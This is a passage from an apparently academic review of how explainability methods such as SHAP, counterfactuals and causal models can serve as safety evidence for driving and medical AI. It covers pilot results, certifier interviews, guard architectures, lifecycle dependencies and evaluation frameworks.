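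They class the first two methods as causal and the other four as non-causal. To compare the two groups at one stage, they give 2 points for a satisfied criterion, 1 for a partially satisfied one and 0 for a failure. The gap is the best causal score minus the best non-causal score, divided by the maximum possible score. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3:

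$$\Delta=\frac{8-3}{8}=62.5\%$$

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at a stage if the gap is at least 30%. Like hazard identification, data management and incident investigation exceed this threshold, with gaps of 50% each. At the other four stages, a non-causal method does at least as well. All three stages still meet the threshold if any single score changes by one step, such as from satisfied to partial. In the worst case, the gap falls to 50% for hazard identification, 37.5% for incident investigation and 33% for data management.

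The larger uncertainty, which these checks don't address, is how to read the standards. Where a standard calls for causal evidence, Priyadershi and colleagues take this to mean evidence about the effect of an intervention, but an engineer might read the same clause as calling for a well-reasoned account of what went wrong. The researchers acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less, and that five of the 19 criteria formalise what the clauses imply instead of following their wording. Two of the five, a measured effect size and control of confounding factors, belong to hazard identification. Without them, the gap at that stage would be between 25% and 75%, so it might not meet the threshold.

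The team also did its own scoring of the methods. It plans to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring without seeing the original results, and has promised to downgrade any verdict they contest. All four researchers work for NVIDIA, which sells driving systems and supplied both the model and the data for the pilot described below. They say the rubric doesn't depend on any NVIDIA product. The verdicts don't obviously favour the company, since its driving models generate reasoning traces, which scored poorly.

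### Why a ranked list cannot state a causal chain

Suppose a car fails to slow down for a cyclist, and SHAP gives image contrast a score of 0.5, the sun's angle 0.3 and the car's speed 0.2. The low sun may have reduced the contrast, causing the detector to miss the cyclist. Or fog may have reduced the contrast, while the sun separately caused a reflection on the lens. The engineers would need different remedies in the two cases, but the scores are consistent with both. More accurate scores would not solve this problem, because they still wouldn't show how the factors affect one another.

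Priyadershi and colleagues base this point on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who distinguishes three levels of causal question. The first is about association, such as how often detectors fail when the windscreen wipers are on. The second is about intervention, such as what would happen if someone switched the wipers on. Detectors may fail more often when the wipers are on because rain causes both the failures and the wiper use, yet switching the wipers on under a clear sky would do little harm. The third is about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Data about associations are not enough to answer the other two kinds of question without further assumptions about causes.

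Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP at the first level. This is right for causes in the world but too simple for the model itself. An engineer can intervene on the model by changing its inputs and running it again, and some versions of SHAP combine many such changes. The result is still a set of averages over inputs. It doesn't show how the sun affected the contrast, because that happened before the image reached the model.

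A structural causal model can represent the whole chain, but its arrows may be wrong. A graph in which the cyclist causes the low sun would still satisfy the first criterion. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore describe admissibility as necessary but not sufficient.

### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on one NVIDIA driving model that produces reasoning traces, using 1,996 real driving clips. They altered the camera images in seven ways, at several severity levels, and measured how far the planned path moved. Including the runs on unaltered images, this gave 79,840 results.

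As the paper predicted, SHAP returned a list, the causal model a graph and the trace a text. The paper rightly calls this a sanity check, not a validation, since nobody would have expected other types of output. The content of the outputs is more informative.

A structural causal model should be able to identify all seven image alterations as causes of a changed path. The one fitted to the data consistently identified only brightness, darkness and random noise. With a less strict statistical threshold it also identified fog, but never motion blur, rain or blocked sensors. A much simpler calculation, the average difference in the path between clean and altered images, showed an effect for all seven.

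The missing arrows don't mean that rain is harmless. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute them to the statistical test that decides whether to draw an arrow. The three alterations with missing arrows had smaller effects, and each was absent from at least 92% of the rows, so the test had too little evidence to detect them.

They describe the simple comparison as correlational evidence that can serve as a screening signal, which seems to understate its strength. The researchers altered the images and compared the results with those from the same clips left unaltered, so the comparison is a controlled experiment. The average difference estimates the effect of an intervention, which is what the second level of Pearl's scheme requires. The experiment doesn't reveal the steps between the rain and the changed path, so it can't replace a causal chain. But where engineers can create the triggering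 condition, they can measure its effect without first discovering a causal graph. The case for a structural causal model is stronger in incident investigation, where investigators can't rerun the crash.

The methods were also poor at diagnosing individual failures. In one clip, the researchers changed the brightness as the car slowly approached a stop signal, and the planned path moved by 32 metres in total. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model had the alteration in its data, but the anomaly it detected pointed to a later symptom. The trace didn't change, although the researchers had selected the clip partly for that reason. In similar silent failures, SHAP placed the true alteration among its top five features 52.9% of the time. When the team tried to identify the alteration from later signals alone, it was right in 30.4% of cases, slightly below the 30.8% it would have achieved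 by always guessing the most common alteration.

SHAP's results may reflect the predictor it was explaining more than SHAP itself. The team applied SHAP to a separate predictor of how far the path would move, which accounted for only about 12% of the variation. No attribution method could reliably rank causes from such a weak predictor.

### Certifiers' doubts

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland in early 2024 about using explanations to certify AI. All had some knowledge of both AI and certification. They agreed that transparency matters but fell into two main groups on certification.

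One group of experts expected explanations to play a minor role, thinking either that performance thresholds and other rules would matter more or that explanations of complex systems could never be reliable and complete enough. The other group, which included many who had used explanation methods successfully, pointed out that these methods had uncovered faults during development. Since certification is supposed to prevent harmful defects, they wanted explanations included as one small piece of evidence among many. Nearly all the experts doubted that anyone could measure explainability, at least without user studies.

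Two interviewees raised a problem with using explanations as evidence. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, and they normally assume that the evidence is correct. But an explanation method can produce false evidence even if everyone is honest. Either manufacturers have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers have to learn enough about explanation methods to check them.

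Another interviewee noted that conventional testing assumes that a test on one input also covers similar inputs, and that competent programmers don't produce software that fails at random. Neither assumption holds reliably for a trained model, because it is hard to say which inputs count as similar and nobody wrote the rules the model follows.

Fresz and colleagues recruited the experts from their own networks, so the interviews can't show how common each view is among certifiers. The researchers expect that more interviews with similarly informed people would add nothing. However, experts from aviation or from another country's regulator might well have raised different concerns.

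The two groups disagree less than it appears, because they have different uses for explanations in mind. Developers can confirm a fault that an explanation suggests, for example by covering the hospital labels on the X-rays. A safety case usually needs evidence that a fault is absent, and an explanation that shows nothing suspicious is only weak evidence of that.

### Readable models or better validation

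Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use only readable models for high-stakes decisions. Jia and colleagues report her argument that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. In a safety case, using a readable model removes the most troublesome assumption, which is that the explanation is faithful to the model.

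Jia and colleagues agree that a readable model is preferable if it performs about as well as an opaque one. They treat explainability as one of six aspects of safety, along with performance, robustness, data management, the human interface and other safety controls, so a large enough gain in performance can justify an opaque model. In their comparison, the convolutional network scored 0.923 and the best readable model, logistic regression, scored 0.827.

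The difference is large but not conclusive. The ordinary neural network and the random forest did worse than logistic regression, so opacity alone brought no advantage. The comparison also left out generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and which Jia and colleagues themselves list as readable. A developer who wants to use an opaque model should have to show that they seriously tried a readable one and that it fell short.

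Rudin's argument is weaker against using post-hoc explanations as evidence than against relying on them to describe a whole model, because an incomplete explanation can still support a narrow claim. For example, an explanation can show that a detector responds to a label without accounting for everything else the detector does.

By contrast, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope for individual medical decisions, and that thorough validation on patients from inside and outside the original hospital is a more direct route to safe use. One of their objections, which McDermid and colleagues share, is that explanations describe a model's behaviour without justifying it. Jia and colleagues reply that clinicians should make this judgement, and that explanations give them a basis for making it. The reply is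 partly fair, but clinicians in the experiments with biased models failed to make that judgement even when the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features.

Validation can also miss a fault when the test data share the feature that the model wrongly relies on, as with the test photographs of bears in snow. If every hospital in the validation uses similar labels, the pneumonia detector may pass and then fail elsewhere. An explanation might reveal the fault earlier, and the team could then choose a hospital with different labels for the next test. In this role, explanations help the team design the validation, and the safety case relies on the validation results.

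### Guards around the model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that any evidence about a machine learning component can support the strongest safety claims. They start with how much testing such claims would need. Critical systems on commercial aircraft must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50–50. Testing alone can't support the claim, because it would take around a billion hours, or about 115,000 years.

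Engineers of conventional systems get around this by examining the design. If they are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, *n* hours of operation without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. A small fleet might operate for 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing without failure would then be enough.

To serve the same purpose, an explanation would have to justify similar confidence that the model is free of faults. A feature ranking that clinicians find sensible justifies far less confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider this work still some way from providing the understanding that assurance requires.

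They recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that can override it. For example, a conventional navigation system can stop a drone from leaving its permitted airspace, whatever the AI does. A hospital could block any recommendation to take a patient off a ventilator until she has passed a breathing trial. The hospital could show that this rule works without explaining the model's reasons. The rule would not help patients whom the model keeps on the ventilator for too long, so the hospital would need another check for them.

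The approach is harder to apply to cars, because a guard has to detect pedestrians, which usually requires machine learning. A simple radar-based emergency brake can avoid this problem, but it doesn't cover every kind of collision and may brake abruptly or unnecessarily. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of protection, in which more capable but less certain systems reduce how often the simple one has to act. They also accept that some applications need much less confidence than an aircraft does, and that carefully designed statistical testing might be enough for those.

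They do see a use for explanations that a separate program can check. If a system rejects a loan application and states what income would have changed the decision, a checker can compare that statement with the lender's policy. They argue that in some applications it doesn't matter how the system produced its decision and explanation, as long as both pass an independent check. This removes the need for fidelity, but only where somebody can write down the policy. For a pedestrian detector, there is no written policy on which pixels make a person. They also warn that developers can manipulate counterfactual explanations.

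### A safety case without explanations

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, has a complete published safety case for its machine learning component, although its models "do not actively explain their outputs". According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the team gave interpretability medium priority, below reliability and fairness.

The team kept the safety argument manageable mainly by restricting the conditions in which the system may operate. SMIRK runs in a simulator, on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Within those limits, the team could set measurable requirements. The component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres, and produce false detections at a rate of no more than 0.1% per image.

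The hazard analysis identified two dangers, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone but can do almost nothing to counteract unnecessary emergency braking. The team therefore added what it calls a safety cage. One part rejects images that don't resemble the training data, and another applies simple rules, for example that pedestrians don't fly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of guard, but the first part is itself a trained neural network, so they would not count it as fully assured.

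SMIRK shows that a team can build a structured safety case without explanations, at least for a narrow task in a simulator. A rule that every safety case must include them would therefore be hard to justify, and it would encourage manufacturers to add heat maps that support no particular claim. It would be more useful for an assessor to ask for evidence that rules out a learned shortcut and to let the manufacturer choose how to provide it.

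That question would be difficult to answer for SMIRK. The team generated all its images in one simulator, with eight types of pedestrian and five simple shapes, such as cones and spheres, as the objects to ignore. The team acknowledges that this particularly limits the value of the examples without pedestrians. A detector could do well on these images by learning that anything more complicated than a cone is a person, and then brake hard for a deer. Heat maps might not reveal this flaw, because they would highlight the pedestrian whether or not the detector had learned that rule, but testing it on a few simulated deer would.

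## How lifecycle dependencies change what an explanation means

An assessor who accepts an explanation as evidence accepts it for one version of a model, with one set of settings, on one screen. All of these are likely to change while the system is in use. A lifecycle dependency exists when a decision or change at one stage alters the content, meaning or validity of an explanation at another. The content changes if the explanation's scores come out differently. The meaning changes if the scores stay the same but readers should draw a different conclusion. The explanation loses its validity if it is no longer true of the model.

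### The same patient on two wards

Suppose a hospital computes a risk score from two measurements, *f* = 2*a* + *b*. A patient has *a* = 4 and *b* = 10, so her score is 18, and the display shows SHAP attributions beside it. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley formula reduces to each input's weight times its distance from the average of a reference group:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

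Somebody has to choose that group. Here are the results for two reasonable choices:

| Reference group | Average *a* and *b* | Average score | Attribution for *a* | Attribution for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ward | 1 and 8 | 10 | 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 | 1 × (10 − 8) = 2 |
| Intensive care | 4 and 5 | 13 | 2 × (4 − 4) = 0 | 1 × (10 − 5) = 5 |

On the general ward, the main reason for the patient's score is *a*. If she moves to intensive care and the display there uses intensive-care averages, the only reason is *b*, because the average intensive-care patient's *a* is as high as hers. The model, the patient and the score are unchanged, and both explanations are correct. The first explains why she scores 8 points more than the average ward patient, and the second why she scores 5 points more than the average intensive-care patient.

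Lowering *a* by 1 would reduce the score by 2, twice as much as lowering *b* by 1, but a nurse in intensive care could easily take the 0 to mean that *a* doesn't matter. Accuracy monitoring can't detect the switch, because every prediction stays the same. Someone who compares the notes from the two wards is the most likely to notice it.

A counterfactual explanation would have stayed the same. An alert that sounds for scores above 15 would stop if *a* fell to 2.5 or *b* fell to 7, whichever ward she is on. Safety teams therefore have to trace the dependencies separately for each type of explanation they use.

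### Data, labels and features

A model learns to predict a label, so the label's definition determines what an explanation is about. The developers of a sepsis model might label patients as septic if they met laboratory criteria, or if a doctor treated them for sepsis. With the second definition, an attribution explains why the model predicted treatment, and a high score for "blood culture ordered" reflects a doctor's suspicion. The display looks the same under either definition, so the doctor reading it probably won't notice which one was used. An evaluator can find out by asking the person who assembled the data.

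How engineers construct features can change the ranking even if the model's output stays the same. Suppose they replace *a* with four hourly readings, each with a weight of 0.5. If all four readings are 4, the patient's score is still 18. On the general ward, a version of SHAP that treats the inputs as independent gives each reading 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while *b* still gets 2. The display puts *b* first, although the four readings together still contribute 6. An engineer may regard this as a purely technical change, so clinicians who remember the old display are more likely to notice the new ranking. Grouping the related scores, as in the hazard-log example, would restore the old one.

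### Equally accurate models

Several models can be about equally good at a task and still work differently. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces some of these differences to developers' choices about the problem, features, training data and model type. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a systematic review, models in a Rashomon set often produce conflicting feature attributions.

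Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, measured the conflict on 2,131 real driving scenes. Their models related a car's action, such as steering left, to the objects around it, and the researchers used feature attribution to rank more than 40 features, such as how far away an object was. They compared 100 models built from boosted decision trees, all within 2% of one another in performance, and 32 graph neural networks within 5% of the best. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, with 1 for identical rankings:

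| Type of model | All predictions | Correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Thirty-two random rankings would score about 0.03 on average, so the graph networks hardly agreed. Some of the disagreement in the first column is probably due to the models picking different objects as the cause of the action. The second column removes that problem, but its figure for graph networks may be too high, because W tends to rise when fewer models are left to compare.

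Models agreed better on the most influential features, with a kappa (another measure of agreement) of 0.6 to 0.9. Spieker and colleagues find this reassuring, but it may not be. The version of kappa they cite assumes that two models would agree by chance half the time, but any two models will agree that most of the 42 features are not among the top few. Models that chose at random would therefore score about 0.91 for the top feature and 0.58 for the top five.

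Training includes random steps. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied three of them separately: the network's starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They trained 100 networks for each condition on five datasets. They then took pairs that gave the same answer for the same input and counted how many of the most important features the two networks shared.

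On the three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the data order or the dropout did. The effects of these three changes differed less on the two image datasets, but Apicella and colleagues used a different type of network for images, so they can't tell whether the data or the network made the difference. On one image dataset, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most half a percentage point, yet at least two networks disagreed on up to about half of the test images. One differing prediction among as many as 100 networks was enough to count as disagreement, but the result still shows that networks with similar accuracy can differ on many individual predictions.

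Each conflicting attribution may be faithful to its own model. The conflict matters when someone treats one model's ranking as knowledge about driving or disease, or assumes that clinicians who approved one model's ranking have also approved its successor's. A hospital that buys a single trained model can't see the conflict, which only a developer who trains and compares several models will notice.

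Apicella and colleagues recommend doing this and reporting how often each feature ranks at the top. They also suggest averaging the attributions, provided that developers show the spread. Averaging makes sense if the hospital also averages the models' predictions. If it runs only one of the models, the average explanation describes the whole group rather than the model making the decision.

### Settings and screens

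Settings other than the reference group can also change an explanation. The risk score's alert would stop if *a* fell by 1.5 or *b* fell by 3. A search for the smallest total change will return the decrease in *a*. But if *a* typically varies by 0.5 between patients and *b* by 3, a search that measures change in those units will return the decrease in *b*, because it is one unit rather than three. A software update could change the default measure without affecting the model. Staff would notice only if they had kept an earlier explanation for the same patient, so the hospital should store the settings with each explanation.

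The interface can change the meaning of an explanation even if every number stays the same. Users are likely to draw different conclusions from "Main reason: *a*" and "*a* is higher than in most patients on this ward". From the second wording, the intensive-care nurse could also have learned that her display made a different comparison. Fidelity tests are unlikely to reveal such problems because the scores are the same under both wordings, so developers have to watch people use the screen.

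### Counterfactuals after a model update

Retraining can invalidate a counterfactual while barely changing the prediction. Suppose the hospital retrains its model on another year of patients and gets *f* = 1.8*a* + 1.1*b*. The patient's score only moves from 18 to 18.2, but lowering *a* to 2.5 now gives 15.5, so the alert stays on. Lowering *b* to 7 gives 14.9, which still turns the alert off. Counterfactuals are fragile in this way because the search for them tends to stop just past the boundary between two outputs.

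In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested how often counterfactuals survive changes to the model. They trained small neural networks on four datasets, two of them medical, and checked each counterfactual against 200 altered networks, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The table gives averages over all eight kinds. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to that feature's typical spread.

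| Method | Breast cancer: still valid | Distance | Diabetes: still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter, a standard search | 67.8% | 1.16 | 58.6% | 0.45 |
| Nearest training case with the other result | 94.8% | 1.55 | 85.9% | 1.20 |
| APΔS, designed for small random changes to the weights | 58.5% | 0.69 | 83.5% | 0.28 |
| RNCE, certified against small changes to the weights | 98.5% | 1.57 | 97.9% | 1.34 |
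| RobX, which looks for stable regions | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 1.36 |

The averages don't show how much the results depend on the kind of change. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the APΔS counterfactuals survived small changes to the weights, but only 11% survived retraining from new starting weights. The method works as intended, since it is designed for small weight changes and not for retraining. Across the four datasets, small weight changes altered about 1% of the networks' predictions, while retraining on a resampled dataset altered 4.9%. A manufacturer that calls its counterfactuals robust should therefore have to name the change it tested.

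On the diabetes data, the more durable RobX counterfactuals required about three times as much change as the standard ones. That may be worthwhile for someone who needs months to act on an explanation, but a clinician deciding today would learn more from the nearest counterfactual, because it shows more precisely what the current output depended on. Both medical datasets are small (569 and 768 cases), and the experiment did not include images.

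Even RobX can do badly when the model keeps changing. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) used artificial data streams in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes gradually changed, and updated their models as new cases arrived. After 2,000 cases on one stream, 29% of the original RobX counterfactuals were still valid for a logistic regression and 35% for a decision tree, though the tree's result varied widely between runs. On a second stream, 71% to 75% were still valid, and on a third, at least 99%.

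Kostrzewa and colleagues kept average validity at 95% or more by making small corrections to the counterfactuals every ten cases. In a hospital, however, correcting a counterfactual would change the advice, so a patient given one target in March would have to be told in June that it had changed. The data streams were artificial and had few features, so they don't show how quickly this would happen with real patients.

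### Drift without a model update

If the model stays the same, a change in the patients can't make an earlier explanation false, because the same input still produces the same output in the same way. But the comparison with other patients may no longer be appropriate. Suppose sicker patients start arriving and the ward's average *a* rises from 1 to 3. With up-to-date averages, the attribution for *a* falls from 6 to 2, level with *b*. With the old averages it stays at 6, but the display compares the patient with a less sick group who are no longer on the ward.

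In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained an isolation forest to detect bank fraud by flagging transactions that are easy to separate from the rest, then applied it unchanged to four later periods. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted, although tests detected no change in how the features related to fraud. The model's explanations became only slightly more spread out, with the top five features' share of importance falling from 18% to 17%.

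Ozechi then tested whether old explanations were faithful to models retrained on later data, by replacing the top features with typical values and measuring how much the new model's score changed. The old explanations remained relevant to the new models' decisions but were consistently less faithful than fresh ones. The gap did not widen from period to period, which suggests that replacing the model reduced faithfulness more than the drift did. The study used one dataset and one explanation method, and its main results concern the top five features, which carried less than a fifth of the total importance.

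Changes in explanations might also warn a hospital that drift is affecting its model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, investigates this for cases where the true outcomes aren't known yet. Such a monitor would need fixed settings, because switching from ward to intensive-care averages would set it off. It would also miss some dangerous changes. If a new treatment makes a high *b* harmless, the predictions may become wrong while the inputs, scores and attributions stay the same, so somebody still has to check what happened to the patients.

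### Lessons from incidents

An investigation can change what an explanation means even if the model stays the same. After discovering that its pneumonia model treats asthma as protective, a hospital might keep the model and add a rule that a doctor must see every patient with asthma. The attribution would still correctly show that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk, but it would no longer indicate that the hospital might send these patients home. An auditor who read the attribution without knowing about the rule would overestimate the danger.

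Investigators also need to recover the explanation that staff saw at the time. This requires the model version, the patient's data, the reference group, the other settings and the screen layout. If they recompute the intensive-care patient's explanation with general-ward averages, they will wrongly conclude that the display showed *a* as the main reason, and they may blame the nurse for ignoring it. Asking her what she saw could reveal the mistake.

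### Circular evidence

Suppose developers see from heat maps that a pneumonia detector uses the hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. They keep retraining it until the heat maps highlight areas inside the lungs, then put those heat maps in the safety case. The heat maps are no longer independent evidence, because the developers chose the model for producing them.

Suppose that every retrained version still uses the label, and that heat maps fail to reveal this for 10% of versions. If the developers try up to 20 versions and stop at the first one that looks clean, they have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of wrongly clearing one, compared with 10% if they check only one version. This assumes that the failures are independent.

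Fresh X-rays would help if the chosen version appeared free of the shortcut only on the images the developers had been using, but not if the method can't reveal the shortcut in that version at all. If the failures are split evenly between these two kinds, the same method would still miss the shortcut in the chosen version slightly more than half the time on fresh images. A second explanation method with its own 10% failure rate would miss it only 10% of the time, if its failures were independent of the first method's.

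That proviso is hard to justify. Explanation methods often disagree, but that doesn't make their failures independent. Two methods could highlight different parts of the lungs and both miss a faint scanner texture. The percentages above are also assumptions. To measure the real rates, researchers would have to plant a shortcut, let a team debug the model with one method, and then count how often fresh images and a second method revealed that the model still relied on the shortcut.

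Until then, a direct test of behaviour, such as blanking out the labels, is safer. If the developers see the results and retrain the model again, they will need new data for the next test.

The problem also arises when developers train a model to give plausible explanations, using an objective such as the one in *Counterfactual Training* (2026). Spieker and colleagues suggest a similar approach for driving, based on people's labels of which objects were relevant, and note that the result would depend on how reliable those labels are. After such training, a high plausibility score is evidence that the training worked, but it is little evidence that the model is safe, though the training may still have improved the model. *Counterfactual Training* also examines resistance to adversarial examples, which is a more useful test because it concerns the model's behaviour.

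Over time, explanations can also affect later models through the hospital's records. If a persuasive explanation leads doctors to treat more patients for sepsis, and the hospital labels treated patients as septic, the next model will be trained on labels that the earlier explanations helped to create. Its attributions may then seem to confirm the old ones. More data from the same ward would reinforce the error. The developers would need labels based on laboratory criteria, or data from a ward that had not used the system.

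### Quality gates and MQG4AI

A team can't manage these dependencies if nobody has written them down. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for recording them, built around quality gates. In product development, a quality gate is a point where a team checks its work against agreed criteria. MQG4AI has one kind of gate for individual design decisions, such as how to evaluate explanations, and another that groups decisions into stages, such as data or development.

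For each decision, the team records what information it needs, which later stages it affects, how to carry it out, who should see the result, what remains uncertain and which risks are involved. The links between decisions form an interdependency graph. The gate for explanation quality, for example, depends on the data preparation, the model's configuration and performance, and the explanation method. Its result can affect the choice of explanation method, deployment and maintenance. If engineers change the data preparation, they can follow the graph to the explanations they need to check.

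Anything missing from the entries is also missing from the graph. The template describes an explanation method by its purpose, applicability, scope, form of result and stage. It has no field for the reference group, so a team would have to add one to catch the switch from *a* to *b*.

Elia and colleagues illustrate the template with a fidelity-robustness score for SHAP and LIME:

$$\text{score}=F\times R$$

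*F* is 1 if the explanations pass both weight and label randomisation tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues, and 0 otherwise. *R* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the importance rankings remain when the team trains and tests on slightly different portions of the data. Elia and colleagues suggest treating scores above 0.8 as good and above 0.9 as "pretty good", and repeating the check whenever the team retrains the model on new data.

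Multiplying the two parts is sensible because it prevents a stable but uninformative explanation from scoring well. Elia and colleagues interpret a score of 1 as meaning that the explanations are perfect for the task, but this is too strong, because passing randomisation tests is weak evidence of fidelity. *R* also fails to separate unstable explanations from real changes in the model. If training on different data produces a model that works differently, faithful explanations should change, but the score falls when they do. Small differences between portions of old data may also be a poor substitute for the drift that occurs when a model is in use.

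The measure of similarity is lenient too. It is the normalised discounted cumulative gain, which divides each feature's importance by a factor that grows with its position in the list, adds up the results and compares the total with that of the ideal order. In the general-ward example, the importances are 6 and 2. If a second explanation puts the two features in the wrong order, a common version of the measure gives

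$$\frac{2/\log_2 2+6/\log_2 3}{6/\log_2 2+2/\log_2 3}=\frac{5.79}{7.26}\approx0.80$$

An explanation that names the wrong main reason would thus come within a hair of the "good" range.

Earlier work tested the score on three types of model and two datasets, but the template as a whole has been tested much less. Elia and colleagues have published it on GitHub and list testing it in a concrete AI project, preferably a medical one, as future work. Elia's doctoral dissertation, *A generic and customizable Methodology based on Quality Gates towards Certifiable AI* (2025), develops the approach further and describes the result as a conceptual and practical foundation. MQG4AI is a reasonable way to organise the record of dependencies, but hospitals do not yet have evidence that using it prevents mistakes.

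### What to redo after a change

Some changes require the team to recompute explanations, while others leave the numbers valid but require someone to reconsider what they mean or whether they are good enough. In the last column, "sourced" means a study tested or recommended the step, and "inferred" means the step follows from the reasoning above.

| Change | Compute again | Judge again | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
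| Developers retrain on new data or corrected labels | All explanations of the model | Fidelity and plausibility | Sourced for counterfactuals (Kostrzewa and Zięba) and for SHAP and LIME quality (Elia and colleagues); otherwise inferred |
| The team learns that a label means something else | Nothing | The meaning of every explanation | Inferred |
| Engineers redefine the features | All explanations of the model | Plausibility and display | Inferred |
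| Developers switch to another algorithm | All explanations of the model | Fidelity and plausibility | Sourced for changes of network design and counterfactuals (Kostrzewa and Zięba); otherwise inferred |
| Developers retrain from new starting weights | All explanations of the model | Plausibility | Sourced for attributions (Apicella and colleagues) and counterfactuals (Kostrzewa and Zięba); otherwise inferred |
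| Someone changes the reference group | Attributions that use it | The comparison that staff think they are seeing | Inferred from the SHAP formula |
| Designers change the screen | Nothing | Understanding and effect on decisions | Inferred |
| The model updates continuously | Counterfactuals that people still rely on | Their validity, at regular intervals | Sourced, on artificial data (Kostrzewa and colleagues) |
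| Patients or conditions drift but the model stays the same | Reference averages and summaries of the whole model | Fidelity and the choice of reference group | Sourced for monitoring fidelity (Ozechi); otherwise inferred |
| An incident reveals a fault or leads to a new rule | The explanation that staff saw, with the original settings | Explanations that the team had previously accepted | Inferred |
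| Developers use explanations to debug or train the model | Explanations of the final model, on fresh data | Their value as evidence, alongside a direct test of behaviour | Inferred |

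## Evaluation frameworks compared

Few teams have the time or money to run every test of an explanation, let alone repeat them all whenever the system changes. An evaluation framework helps a team decide which tests to run, who should take part and in what order. Most published frameworks come from general research on explanations and do not mention hazards, but a few come from medicine or safety engineering.

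### Tests with and without people

The usual starting point is a three-level scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*:

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example for a diagnosis system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A calculation that stands in for quality | The deletion test on its heat maps |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers guess the model's output from a heat map |
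| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task | Doctors make diagnoses with the system's help |

For the top level, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recommends comparing doctors' performance with a reasonable baseline. Such tests cost the most but are the most relevant to safety. Many medical experiments fall between the levels, because real doctors take part but work on written cases.

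Simpler tests are useful only if they predict results in the real task. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) quotes Doshi-Velez and Kim as recommending tests without people mainly for kinds of model that researchers have already validated. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), the scheme allows simplified tasks when evaluators can't fully recreate the real goal, such as finding errors in safety-critical work. This compromise is necessary because a fully realistic test could endanger people, for example by driving a train towards someone.

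But results from simplified tasks can mislead. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people's success at guessing a model's output from an explanation had limited power to predict success in real tasks.

### From information to outcome

An explanation has to give a person information that improves their understanding of the system, and this understanding has to improve something that matters, such as a decision. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) classifies tests by which of these three steps they examine. Fidelity metrics assess the information. Asking people which factors most affect the model's output tests their understanding. Measuring trust, or the accuracy of the person and the system together, assesses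 the outcome.

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. People can misunderstand a faithful explanation without realizing it. A good outcome also doesn't show that people understood the explanation. For example, their trust may rise simply because the display appears to justify the output.

Testing only the outcome doesn't show why an explanation failed. In the experiment with biased models, the researchers could have asked clinicians what they thought the model was using, to find out whether the clinicians had overlooked the bone highlighted in the heat maps or had noticed it without realising what it meant. A clearer map might fix the first problem, but the second would need a caption or training.

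Speith and Langer also sorted the methods from an earlier review and found none that measured outcomes without people. A team that needs evidence about outcomes should therefore expect to run trials with users.

### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, recommend separate tests for the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the form that information takes on the display, and the way the system communicates it to the user. They compare this to software testing, in which programmers test individual units, then groups of units, then the whole application, and finally whether it meets its users' needs. The algorithm may have several parts to test, as LIME does.

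Separate tests can distinguish a correct explanation from an effective one. Sokol and Vogt describe an effective but incorrect explanation as dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one as wasted effort. A study that only asked users how helpful they found the system could score the dangerous explanation higher.

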